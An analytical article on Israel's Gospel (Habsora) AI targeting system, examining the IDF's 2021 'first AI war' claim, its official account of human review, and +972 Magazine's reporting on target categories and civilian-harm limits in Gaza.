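# Israel's Gospel (Habsora) targeting system and the 2021 "first AI war" claim

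## The May 2021 Gaza operation and the claim of a first AI war

Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, is software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) uses to point intelligence analysts to buildings and other objects in the Gaza Strip that the air force might bomb. The IDF first used it in May 2021 in Operation Guardian of the Walls, an 11-day operation against Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Within about two weeks of the ceasefire, the Israeli press was reporting that the military called the operation the first artificial-intelligence war. Gospel became widely known only in November 2023, when +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation into the bombing of Gaza. Because the system is secret, almost everything public about it comes from IDF statements,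 officers' talks and anonymous sources.

### Why the air force ran short of targets

A target bank is the stock of places and people that a military has prepared as targets before or during a war. The Washington Post described Israel's in a December 2024 investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, kept a list of exact coordinates for Hamas and Hezbollah (the Lebanese armed group) targets, down to a particular tunnel or the floor of an apartment building. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the bank.

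+972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* cites several anonymous sources who said that the IDF has target files on the vast majority of potential targets in Gaza, including homes, and that each file gives the number of civilians a strike is likely to kill.

That number is there because of the law of war. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives and fighters. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and that comparison requires an estimate of the harm. The estimate alone doesn't determine whether an attack is lawful, because the law sets no acceptable number of deaths.

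All this took time, and heavy bombing could empty the target bank within days. Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff from 2019 to January 2023, recalled in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year. At that rate, the roughly 1,500 targets the IDF struck in May 2021 would have taken thirty years to prepare. In July 2023 The Jerusalem Post wrote that the IDF could now double the bank during a conflict "instead of running out of targets".

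### The Targets Directorate

When Kochavi became chief of staff in 2019, he ordered the creation of the Targets Directorate to bring together every unit involved in finding targets and help them find targets faster. Israel National News reported the opening of its centre at the Gelilot base, where Military Intelligence would for the first time combine data science and machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) to find targets. By then the centre had been running for about a month and, on Kochavi's orders, was prioritising the south to prepare for fighting in Gaza. Tamir Hayman, then head of Military Intelligence, said at the ceremony that the centre's job was to deliver quality along with quantity.

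In *שיבוש אזרחי, מודיעין צבאי* ("Civilian disruption, military intelligence"), an article in the IDF's own journal, Davidi traces the change to 2010, when Kochavi took over Military Intelligence and began tying its work more closely to strikes and ground operations. Intelligence collectors and analysts began working in joint teams. The teams that produced targets were among those that got the most attention and resources, and their success was easy to measure. Davidi credits AI with industrialising the "target factory", but also writes that the volume and pace of machine output reduced the human role in approving it, in some cases almost to nothing. Davidi is writing there about intelligence research before October 2023, and doesn't mention Gospel or specify how far the human role had shrunk by May 2021.

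### Eleven days in May

Operation Guardian of the Walls ran from 10 to 21 May 2021 and was mainly an air campaign, with no Israeli ground invasion of Gaza. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IDF struck some 1,500 Hamas and Islamic Jihad targets, including tunnels, rocket launchers and commanders' homes. It also brought down high-rise buildings in Gaza City. Armed groups in Gaza fired about 4,360 rockets, according to TPS's *4,360 Rocket Attacks; 25 Senior Terrorists Killed* (2021).

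The UN humanitarian office's *Protection of Civilians Report* (OCHA, 2021) says that 256 Palestinians died in Gaza, including 66 children and 40 women. Thirteen people died in Israel, including two children.

### Who called it the first AI war

The phrase reached the public through Ahronheim, The Jerusalem Post's military reporter, who wrote in *Israel’s operation against Hamas was the world’s first AI war* that the military "is calling Operation Guardian of the Walls the first artificial-intelligence war". The word "world's" appears in the headline. An unnamed senior officer whom the newspaper quoted at the time claimed a first for only one military, which is much easier to defend. The officer spoke of "a first-of-its-kind campaign for the IDF", in a quotation that The Jerusalem Post repeated in September 2025.

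Press reports still kept using the label. Two months after the war, Ahronheim's *The AI game changer* repeated that the IDF had called the operation the first AI war, and Defense News' *Israel pushes military digital transformation in the age of 'artificial intelligence war'* attributed the expression to "Israeli officials". None of these reports attributes it to a named officer. The closest to a first-hand account comes from Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington organisation that favours close US-Israeli defence ties. The IDF's intelligence division briefed him on its AI in 2021, and he told The Washington Post that all the senior commanders "wanted to talk about" was "the world's first AI war". The newspaper's reporters judged that the commanders had seized on the war as a promotional opportunity.

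### What the tools were said to do

Ahronheim's first article named three programs that soldiers of Unit 8200 had developed, and they did quite different jobs.

Gospel generated recommendations for the research division of Military Intelligence. Analysts there used them to produce targets, which they passed to the air force. The IDF's later descriptions match this account of how the work was divided between software and analysts.

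Alchemist used machine learning to warn troops in the field of possible attacks, and every unit commander in the field had it on a tablet. Its performance in the war is hard to judge from one case. The only soldier killed in the fighting, Staff Sergeant Omer Tabib, died in an attack near Netiv Ha'asara, where troops had received a warning about anti-tank fire. Ahronheim did not report whether the warning came from Alchemist.

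Little has been reported about Depth of Wisdom beyond its name. Ahronheim listed it as a program used in the fighting but did not say what it did. More than three years later, The Washington Post's reporters, who had interviewed over a dozen people familiar with the IDF's systems, also listed it without explaining its function.

The military also used other software in the operation. Unit 9900, which handles satellite and aerial imagery, automatically detected changes in terrain, and Ahronheim reported that its troops used satellite images to find 14 rocket launchers next to a school. Once the military has approved its targets, a planning system called Fire Factory calculates munition loads, ranks the targets, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023). *The Israeli Military’s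 Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) dates Fire Factory's first use in combat to the 2021 operation.

Defense News reported that an experimental formation called the Ghost unit used drone swarms and AI in the May fighting. OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, makes the much stronger claim that the drones found and attacked targets with no human intervention after launch. But an AI program wrote that summary, and it is weak evidence for so large a claim.

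### A hundred targets a day

The best-known figure from the war, 100 new targets a day, comes from Kochavi's 2023 Ynetnews interview. He described the Targets Directorate as a "machine" powered by AI and staffed by hundreds of officers and soldiers. He said it generated targets at that rate once it was activated in Guardian of the Walls, and that the IDF attacked half of them.

At 100 new targets a day, the machine would have produced at most 1,100 over the 11 days, and fewer if it was not running at that pace from the first day. On Kochavi's figures, half of these were struck, or at most 550, so nearly two thirds of the 1,500 targets struck must have come from elsewhere, most likely the existing bank. Ahronheim reported that the IDF had gathered "thousands" of targets in Gaza over the two years before the war, and "hundreds" in real time during it. AI may well have helped to fill the bank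 in those two years, but most of the bombing did not depend on targets found during the war.

The comparison with 50 targets a year also overstates the software's effect. Going from 50 a year to 100 a day is a 730-fold increase. But if the IDF gathered even two thousand targets in the two years before May 2021, it was already finding nearly three a day, and the wartime increase was only about 35-fold. Part of that increase came from the war itself, because a launcher reveals its position when it fires. The real-time targets Ahronheim described included launchers aimed at Tel Aviv and Jerusalem. Kochavi also gave a much lower figure while still chief of staff. At a military intelligence conference covered by JNS, he said that the IDF now produced as many targets in a month or two, depending on the arena, as it used to identify in a year, which is a six- to twelvefold increase.

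A colonel whom the IDF identifies only as Yoav, the commander of data science and AI in Unit 8200, said at Tel Aviv University that new digital methods had "helped produce 200 new target assets" during the operation, The Jerusalem Post reported. This figure differs from Kochavi's by a factor of five, which at first looks like a contradiction.

Yoav's figure of 200 and Kochavi's 1,100 do not necessarily conflict. Yoav described a method for finding people. The unit starts from a known group, works out each member's close circle of contacts, calculates relevant features, ranks the results and sets a threshold, and intelligence officers' feedback then improves the algorithm. The successes he cited involved a commander of a Hamas missile squad and one of Hamas's anti-tank missile units. Kochavi was counting the output of a whole directorate, presumably including launchers, tunnels and buildings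 that analysts found by any means. The 200 could easily be part of the 1,100. Or the two officers may have meant different things by "target", since a "target asset" could be a lead that analysts still had to develop.

The Washington Post, also citing a talk by an 8200 commander at Tel Aviv University, gives a third figure, reporting that the IDF used data science to hit 450 targets in the war. *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, gives 200, as does The Jerusalem Post. The Washington Post's passage also puts the war in June rather than May, which is a reason to treat it with caution. The IDF has published no breakdown by type of target, method or day, so outsiders cannot reconcile the numbers.

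Yoav also acknowledged that the unit's platforms "go crazy with a lot of edge cases during wartime", and said the team updated its systems 150 times in ten days.

### Was it the first?

The claim is false if it means that no military had used AI in a war before. An IDF officer explained in The Algemeiner's *Artificial Intelligence Shapes the IDF in Ways Never Imagined* (2017) that the IDF had used algorithms in the 2014 Gaza war to analyse rocket launches and enemy conduct and to forecast the next 24 hours. In 2017 the Pentagon announced Project Maven, whose software scans drone footage and flags vehicles, people and weapons for intelligence staff. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that militaries have used computers for decades to collect and automatically process intelligence for targeting.

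The remaining claim is about how much AI was used, and the same claim is easy to make about later wars. The former senior officer who spoke to The Jerusalem Post in September 2025 called the war that began in October 2023 the first AI war. An article in The Jerusalem Post called the 2025 war between Israel and Iran the first large-scale conflict in which AI was indispensable. By 2026, Ynetnews' *The first AI war?* described a new campaign against Iran as possibly the first full-scale AI war, with Gaza as the pilot. Accounts also differ on the first "digital war". Yoav said that people referred to the 2021 operation that way, while Nati Cohen, a former head of IDF communications, told Defense News that it was the 2014 war.

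A narrower claim holds up better. The senior officer told Ahronheim that, for the first time, a multidisciplinary centre had produced hundreds of targets relevant to the fighting as it developed. As a description of the IDF's organisation, this fits what is known of the Targets Directorate.

### What the IDF showed and what it asserted

The IDF showed that it could strike about 1,500 targets in 11 days and could find and kill senior men in hiding, such as Bassem Issa, Hamas's brigade commander for Gaza City, who died in a tunnel under a high-rise. But outsiders can't tell from a successful strike whether an algorithm, an informer or a wiretap led to it, and Sylvia notes that the IDF has yet to let them examine its systems. In JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment*, a group of retired US officers credited Israel with "impressive advances in identifying and precisely striking targets", but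 they were giving an expert opinion on the campaign, not testing the software.

Ahronheim reported that the military also believed AI had shortened the fighting. But the senior officer also boasted that a steady supply of new targets allowed the military "to continue to fight as long as it needs to". Faster targeting could shorten the fighting or allow it to continue, and the IDF offered no evidence of which it did in May 2021.

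One claim that was eventually tested concerned the "Metro", Hamas's tunnel network. Before the war, Unit 9900 used AI to help map the network from drone images, photographs and sensors, according to Israel National News. When the fighting ended, the IDF's spokesman announced that some 100 kilometres of it had been destroyed (Shoval, 2021, *Israel destroyed 100 km of Hamas tunnels and killed 25 top operatives*). Military sources told Ahronheim that they knew almost everything about the network, and the IDF said that Hamas would find it nearly impossible to reuse the parts that had been hit.

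By late 2023 Hamas had repaired those tunnels and was using them, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*. The Jerusalem Post (2023) reported that the May 2021 tactics had been only partially successful. Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, claimed after the 2021 fighting that Israel had damaged about 3% of the tunnels, but The Media Line's *Why Are 60% of Gaza’s Tunnels Intact, and Can Israel Destroy Them?* notes that nobody independently verified this figure. The map may still have been accurate, since bombs can fail to collapse a tunnel even when its exact position is known. The IDF has never published the map.

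## How the Israeli military says Gospel works

The IDF mentioned Gospel in public well before the war that began in October 2023. One of the earliest mentions was of a top innovation award that the system won in 2020, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, Brumfiel's (2023) report for the US broadcaster NPR. Since then, the IDF has described Gospel in two main texts, a short post from the fourth week of the war that promoted the system and a much longer statement from June 2024 that defended it.

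### The "target factory" post

On 2 November 2023 the IDF published a press release offering "a glimpse" of its "target factory", the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"* (2023) quotes the IDF in English as writing that Gospel "allows the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The software extracts up-to-date intelligence and produces a recommendation for an intelligence analyst. The IDF said its goal was "a complete match" between what the machine recommends and what a person identifies.

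Brumfiel reported that the analyst then decides whether to pass the target on. Approved targets go to the air force and the navy, and to ground commanders through an app called Pillar of Fire on their military phones. An unnamed spokesperson said in the post that the attacks caused "great damage to the enemy and minimal harm to those not involved".

The goal of a complete match makes the human analyst the standard for the software. But a match measures accuracy only if analysts reach their own judgement, since an analyst who accepted every recommendation would also produce a complete match. The IDF also needs to record what analysts reject. JINSA's report on the May 2021 fighting found that the software had plenty of examples of targets to learn from but lacked examples of things analysts had ruled out, because the IDF had not kept them. Misztal told Brumfiel in 2023 that he hoped the IDF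 had since fixed this.

The IDF also announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza, according to The Washington Post, but "helped" could mean anything from finding a target to adding a detail to its file. Other figures from the same days are hard to reconcile. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), a senior intelligence official said that 90% of the targets hit through the joint work of AI and hundreds of intelligence staff were now found and struck in real time. Applied to all 11,000 targets, that would mean about 370 new ones a day, while Ynetnews put the Targets Directorate's average output at about 150 a day. The 90% may describe only the latest fighting, after the ground invasion began.

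### From suggestion to strike

By mid-2024, press reports citing anonymous sources had accused the IDF of letting software choose whom and what to bomb. The IDF (2024) responded on 18 June with a statement on its use of "data technologies", last updated on 19 October 2026. The statement is the fullest official account of the targeting procedure.

The process starts with intelligence the IDF already holds, which can include satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, reports from human sources, sensor readings, enemy documents and open sources. Gospel combines large amounts of data from separate datasets and suggests that the analyst look more closely at physical objects that are more likely than others to be linked to an armed group. The IDF gives no example, but *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) gives a hypothetical one. If satellite images, phone data and an informer's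 reports all link one militant to the same building, the software could flag that building to an analyst studying the militant.

The analyst must then independently examine the suggestion, its sources and any other relevant information to determine whether the object is a military objective. A binding procedure of the Intelligence Directorate defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. An apartment where fighters store weapons, for instance, can qualify through its use. Under the international rule, destroying the object must also offer a definite military advantage, a requirement the IDF's summary leaves out. John Merriam, a US Army lawyer, writes in Articles of War's *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023) that Israel accepts the whole rule.

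If the analyst concludes that the object is a target, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it. The work of intelligence then largely gives way to that of operations. A military official described the whole sequence in seven stages in i24NEWS's *IDF: 'NAZA' documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The official was answering *NAZA*, a documentary based on anonymous testimony from Israeli intelligence personnel. The analyst's work and the second officer's check make up the first two stages, and the other five are:

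- Operational planners from outside intelligence choose the munition, the timing and the desired effect.
- Military lawyers review the plan, and can impose conditions or send it back.
- An operational commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, then approves, restricts or rejects the strike.
- Shortly before the strike, staff check new surveillance or intelligence, which can lead them to change the plan or cancel it.
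- Afterwards, a separate unit assesses the result.

A central point in the IDF's defence is that Gospel is used only near the start of the targeting process. The official argued that an analyst who sees a high early estimate of civilian deaths may wrongly assume that the strike went ahead on that basis. Planners, the official said, may since have narrowed the target, changed the weapon or received new data on who had left the area.

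Some outsiders with knowledge of the system support this account. Elliott reports that the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan call the use of such tools "a very preliminary" part of the process. Mimran, who has worked for the government on targeting, also says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject the machine's proposed targets and send them back.

The best outside description of the legal review comes from Merriam. In 2015 the IDF invited him and Michael Schmitt, a professor, to study how it chose targets, and they interviewed its lawyers, commanders and operators. He writes that lawyers from the International Law Department review each target that planners propose to determine whether it is a military objective and identify possible proportionality problems. More experts, including reservists, join the department when fighting breaks out. Merriam found the lawyers exceptionally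 competent and Israel's legal positions "well within the mainstream". But he visited five years before Gospel's innovation award, and he says he had no inside information on how the IDF was carrying out its strikes in 2023. His account is good evidence that the IDF had a serious system of legal review, but it can't show how well that system coped with the number of targets in the later war.

### What the IDF rules out

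According to the IDF, an analyst may not identify a target solely from a Gospel suggestion, however accurate the tool is, and no technology may replace a person in deciding that something is a target. The IDF also forbids strikes "on a category basis". For example, a commander could not give blanket approval for attacks on every home of a certain kind, because each strike needs its own assessment of military advantage and civilian harm.

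The ban on approval by category matters because the IDF does use numerical thresholds for expected civilian harm. In a reply to a New York Times article on the first weeks of the war, the IDF said that a strike may need approval from a higher command if the estimate exceeds a threshold. On this account, the threshold determines who may approve the strike, and that commander must still judge whether the harm would be excessive. The official who spoke to i24NEWS suggested that a person in *NAZA* had confused such a threshold with permission to kill that number of civilians. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* that the IDF repeated the denial in its response to the film, saying its directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander.

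Most of these statements describe what IDF rules permit, but some are about what has happened. In the same response, the IDF said that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike", and its spokesperson had said in September 2026 that only humans select and approve strikes. A single documented case to the contrary could disprove such a claim, whereas a breach of the rules would not make the IDF's description of them wrong.

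### How Gospel differs from Lavender

The IDF's June 2024 statement also covers Lavender, a separate system that press reports often mention together with Gospel. Unlike Gospel, which concerns physical objects, Lavender concerns people. The IDF describes it as a database that organises several layers of existing intelligence on members of armed groups in Gaza. The IDF says the database is not a list of confirmed fighters whom it may attack, and that being in it is not enough to make someone a target.

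Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender differently, as software that scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. It relies partly on the public talk in which the Unit 8200 officer described ranking people and setting a threshold, but it says the officer may have meant another tool built on the same technology. The IDF told The Guardian in 2024 that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This seems to conflict with the officer's talk, unless the IDF distinguishes between predicting that someone is a terrorist and ranking people for an analyst to examine.

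Less is public about how Gospel works internally. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses positive-unlabelled learning, the same technique as the tool in the talk. Developers give the software some confirmed examples, such as known weapons stores, and many unlabelled cases, and it looks for cases that resemble the confirmed ones. Human Rights Watch's view is an informed guess, though it would fit JINSA's finding that the IDF had kept no record of rejected targets.

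In practice, the line between objects and people may be less clear. If the IDF is interested in a building because a suspected militant lives there, the suggestion is only as reliable as the judgement about the militant. The Washington Post called Gospel an "umbrella system" and reported that estimates from various algorithms fed into it. The IDF says only that Gospel draws on "disparate datasets", and does not say whether Lavender is one of them. Mimran told Brumfiel that Gospel's recommendations could include individual fighters, which contradicts the IDF's description.

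### The argument from precision

The IDF argues that such tools make strikes more accurate and so protect civilians. It says Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides its military assets among civilians, so analysts have far more material than they can search by hand. For example, an analyst might miss a recent report that fighters had left a building and approve a target that was no longer valid. Software that quickly finds the relevant reports lowers that risk. The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had, "if anything", "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate.

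The tools can also find things that people would overlook. A former military leader told the newspaper that image recognition could pick out tiny changes in years of satellite footage that might indicate a buried rocket launcher, and that it cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Speed can also save soldiers' lives. Ynetnews reported that a sensor once detected a Hamas squad about to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli troops, and that within six minutes intelligence staff had gathered more information and a jet had struck the squad. It did not report whether Gospel played a part.

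The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* (2026) offers a related defence of the software that estimates collateral damage, arguing that calculating expected harm is not in itself evidence of an intention to cause it. The documentary takes its title from the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, told The Media Line, the news agency that produced the article, that a bomb hitting one side of a building might damage the house next door, while an attack from the other side would send the blast into an open space. AI can help planners compare such options and choose a weapon and a direction of attack that do less harm.

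This is a good argument for modelling the effects of a strike, but that modelling happens at a later stage than Gospel's, and planning a strike well doesn't correct a mistake in choosing the building. The IDF's case for Gospel therefore rests on the claim that analysts make fewer mistakes with it than without it. That is plausible, since computers are good at searching large amounts of data, but the IDF has published no comparison.

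Fewer mistakes per target would not necessarily mean fewer civilian deaths overall. After a briefing at an IDF unit's headquarters, The Jerusalem Post reported that the unit had gone from finding and approving 10 targets in 10 days to approving about 100, and that it can now pursue lower-level targets it would once have ignored. If the air force strikes ten times as many targets, the average harm per strike has to fall by 90% to keep the total the same. Misztal argues in The Washington Post that finding and destroying enemy capabilities faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties.

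### Does Gospel produce targets?

In a November 2023 post, the IDF presented Gospel as a way to "produce targets" with automatic tools. Its statement first published in June 2024 says the tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own". Taken literally, the two claims are compatible. In the 2023 post, the software produced a recommendation and a person made the identification, and the 2024 statement denies only that the tools select or generate targets "on their own". The IDF also seems to have used "target" in two senses. In the post it could mean anything the targeting process produced, while in the statement an object becomes a target only after an analyst has identified it.

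The emphasis changed much more. The post celebrated speed and credited AI by name. In the statement, the IDF calls Gospel a "technical tool" and mentions artificial intelligence only when rejecting claims about autonomous selection. Because the IDF had already said that Gospel works with the help of AI, the denial is best read as being about autonomy, not about whether the software is AI.

Neither description specifies how much work the analyst does before a recommendation becomes a target. Both would be accurate whether the analyst spent a minute or a day on each building.

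### What the IDF has not published

Several facts would help outsiders judge the official account, and the IDF has not released them:

- Error rates. The IDF says that the tools reduce the risk of errors, but not how often Gospel suggests an object with no military use, or how often analysts fail to notice.
- Inputs. The IDF lists the kinds of intelligence its analysts use in general, but not which of them Gospel draws on or how it weighs them. Misztal's list for Brumfiel, which included phone messages, drone footage and seismic sensors, was a statement of what was likely.
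- Review times. The IDF requires an analyst to explore each suggestion "thoroughly", but gives no minimum or average time.
- Disagreements. An analyst is free to reject a suggestion, but the IDF has not said how often this happens, whether anyone reviews the rejection, or whether the software learns from it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it is in use. Yoav did say that officers' feedback improved Unit 8200's method for finding people, but the IDF has not said whether the same is true of Gospel.

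## What +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in November 2023

On 30 November 2023, nearly eight weeks into the war, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the investigation by Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that made Gospel widely known. Abraham argued that the bombing of Gaza had become so destructive because the IDF had widened the range of things it would bomb, relaxed its limits on civilian deaths, and used AI to produce targets faster than ever. Gospel takes up only a few paragraphs of the long article.

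Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, all anonymous, including military intelligence and air force personnel who had taken part in operations in Gaza. The article also draws on Palestinian testimony, data and documentation from Gaza, and official Israeli statements.

Official figures support much of what Abraham wrote about the scale of the bombing. But his account of why the IDF chose certain buildings comes mainly from the seven anonymous sources. Several of them were describing earlier wars, and Abraham did not specify how many had served since the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Five sources confirmed that target files for homes include an estimate of civilian deaths, and three explained the purpose of bombing high-rises. The phrase "mass assassination factory" came from one former intelligence officer.

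### Four kinds of target

According to the sources, the targets that Israeli aircraft had struck in Gaza fell roughly into four categories:

- Tactical targets are ordinary military ones, such as armed cells, rocket launchers, weapons stores and headquarters.
- Underground targets are mainly tunnels. Some run beneath homes, so a strike can bring down the houses above them.
- Power targets (*matarot otzem* in Hebrew) are high-rises and residential towers in the middle of cities, and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices.
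- Operatives' homes, also called family homes, are private houses that the air force destroys in order to kill one resident whom the IDF suspects of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

### Power targets

Three sources who had helped plan or carry out strikes on power targets in earlier operations said the aim was to put "civil pressure" on Hamas. Destroying a prominent building was meant to shock and frighten civilians, who would then press Hamas to stop fighting.

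One source said that the IDF would never hit a high-rise without something it could define as a military target, but that the target usually lacked the military value to justify bringing down the whole building. Another described instructions to look for high-rises in which half a floor could be linked to Hamas, and came to see that floor as an excuse for much wider destruction.

The sources' claim about the purpose of these strikes is hard to test from outside. If every power target has some link to Hamas in its file, proof of a Hamas office in the building would not refute that claim. Only internal orders or testimony from planners could show why the building was struck.

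Israeli officials have said some of this in public, though. In the last four days of the 2014 war, the IDF bombed three residential blocks in Gaza City and a high-rise in Rafah. +972 Magazine reported that the security establishment explained these strikes as a message that "nothing is immune anymore" and a way to push Hamas towards a ceasefire. In the fighting of November 2018, the IDF hit high-rises, shopping centres and the building of Al-Aqsa, a television station affiliated with Hamas. An air force officer said at the time that attacking power targets had "a very significant effect on the other side", and that the IDF had done it without killing anyone. So the IDF used the category openly and valued its psychological effect, but the claim that the main purpose was to harm civilian life rests on the sources' own understanding, which some had picked up only implicitly.

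In May 2021 Israel struck nine power targets, all high-rises. The best known is the Al-Jalaa Tower, which housed apartments and the offices of the Associated Press, Al Jazeera and other news organisations. The IDF said the building was a Hamas military target, and +972 Magazine's sources said it was a power target. Both statements could be true under the sources' definition of the term.

One security source said that the 2021 strikes were also supposed to give the Israeli public "a victory image", and that they failed to influence Hamas, which cared little about the buildings. The same source said that when the IDF found something connected to Hamas in a high-rise, it could have hit only that part of the building with more accurate weapons. This criticism concerns the choice of weapon, which comes well after the stage at which the IDF says it uses Gospel.

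Until 2023, the sources said, the IDF attacked power targets only when they were empty. Clearing a high-rise took two to three hours, during which the military phoned residents, fired warning missiles and checked drone footage to see that people were leaving. A source who knew the tactic well said the people compiling these targets did not worry about civilian deaths because they assumed the number would always be zero. That assumption would not hold if the air force later struck such a building without clearing it.

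The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, told reporters that it no longer used "roof knocking", a small warning strike on the roof, "where there is an enemy". +972 Magazine found at least two cases in which Israel had brought down whole residential high-rises without warning. Israel bombed the 12-storey Al-Taj building in Gaza City on 25 October, and residents said that the collapse buried about 120 people. Six days later, Israel bombed the eight-storey Al-Mohandseen building in Nuseirat, in the area where it had told people from the north to flee. Journalists estimated that more than 150 people died. Abraham wrote that he was assuming high-rises like these were power targets.

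On 11 October 2023, the IDF's spokesperson said that about half of the targets it had bombed in the first five days of the war, 1,329 of 2,687, were power targets. In the whole of the May 2021 operation, nine out of 1,500 were.

The 1,329 power targets can hardly all have been toppled high-rises. The IDF said it dropped about 4,000 tons of bombs in those five days, or 1.5 tons per target, and one of the sources said that bringing down a high-rise takes six planes and several tons of bombs. The IDF also counted 312 power targets in one neighbourhood, Al-Furqan. By 2023 the label probably covered many smaller buildings, or several targets within one building, which would make the comparison with 2021 less dramatic than it looks. The IDF's spokesperson spoke of damage to "operational headquarters" and to assets that armed groups kept inside residential buildings, and did not describe the strikes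 as pressure on civilians.

### "Collateral Damage 5" and the homes of junior operatives

The IDF authorises strikes on private homes when the estimate of civilian deaths in the target file is no higher than a set limit, called the collateral damage level. One source explained that when the general directive is "Collateral Damage 5", "we can act on all target files that are five or less".

Suppose the target bank holds four houses, and strikes on them are estimated to kill 2, 5, 9 and 15 people. If the limit is 5 deaths per strike, the air force may strike two of the houses. Raising the limit to 10 allows it to strike three, which increases the number of available targets by half even though no analyst or program has found a new one.

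The sources also said the IDF had become less selective about whom it would bomb at home. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said the IDF had not regularly marked the homes of junior Hamas members in the past. Strikes on houses rated Collateral Damage 5 were not always approved then, and approval required that a senior commander was known to live there. The official believed the IDF could now mark the home of any Hamas fighter, regardless of rank. The official prefaced this with "to my understanding", so it is weaker evidence than a first-hand account of a current order.

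Another source said that after 7 October a senior intelligence officer told his officers the goal was to kill as many Hamas operatives as possible, and that the IDF significantly relaxed its criteria on harm to civilians. According to this source, the IDF sometimes bombed a wide area around a phone signal to save the time needed to find a more exact location. In one case, the sources said, commanders knowingly approved the killing of hundreds of civilians in an attempt to kill a single top Hamas commander, whereas the limit for a senior figure in earlier operations had been dozens of civilian deaths.

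The civilian harm Israel has accepted in strikes has varied widely. In 2002 the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, then the head of Hamas's military wing, killing him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. After the outcry, the IDF used a quarter-ton bomb on a meeting of Hamas leaders in 2003 because it feared killing civilians in the building, and the leaders escaped.

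The killing of families in 2023 is better documented than the orders. According to UN data cited by +972 Magazine, at least 312 families had lost ten or more members by 11 November, compared with 20 families in the whole 2014 war. Amnesty International investigated a 10 October strike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood, which killed 40 people. It found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was not there at the time. Abraham had no figures on how often a strike on a home killed the person it targeted.

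### What the sources said about Gospel

The reporting contains few claims about Gospel itself. Intelligence sources said it produces, "among other things", automatic recommendations to attack private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad live. One source said it processes more data than "tens of thousands of intelligence officers" could, and recommends places to bomb in real time. The sources added that because most senior Hamas officials go into the tunnels when a war starts, the system makes it possible to find and attack the homes of relatively junior men.

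The former officer who spoke of a "mass assassination factory" said that the "emphasis is on quantity and not on quality", and that a person checks each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. A source who had worked in the Targets Directorate said that staff there prepared targets automatically, followed a checklist and felt that their superiors judged them by how many they produced. Both were describing how the IDF organises the work around the software. An office's incentives could make its checks hasty or careful whether it used Gospel or a much simpler program.

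None of the sources said that Gospel had recommended a high-rise as a power target. +972 Magazine's report sorts air strikes in Gaza into four categories, regardless of how the IDF found the targets, and the sources directly tied only one category, operatives' homes, to Gospel. Human Rights Watch later read the report as saying that Gospel produces all four kinds of target. The words "among other things" allow that reading, but Abraham's report doesn't show that it is correct. Gospel also isn't needed to explain the strikes on power targets, since the IDF was already bombing them in 2014, five years before it created the Targets Directorate.

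One source loosely connected the two subjects, saying that the drive to generate large numbers of targets automatically was a realisation of the Dahiya Doctrine. The doctrine, which the IDF developed from its 2006 war in Lebanon, is to use disproportionate force against civilian and government infrastructure so that the population presses an armed group to stop. Power targets seem to Abraham to come from the same logic. A shared doctrine might explain why the IDF wanted both automated target generation and power targets, but it isn't evidence that the software picked the buildings.

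### How fast the IDF was bombing

+972 Magazine gives the number of targets that Israel struck in five rounds of fighting. Dividing by the number of days gives these averages:

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Pillar of Defense, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Protective Edge, 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
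| Guardian of the Walls, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| The 2023 war, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

In 2023, the IDF struck targets at about three times the 2021 rate. It averaged 537 a day in the first five days of the war and still averaged 410 a day over the next thirty.

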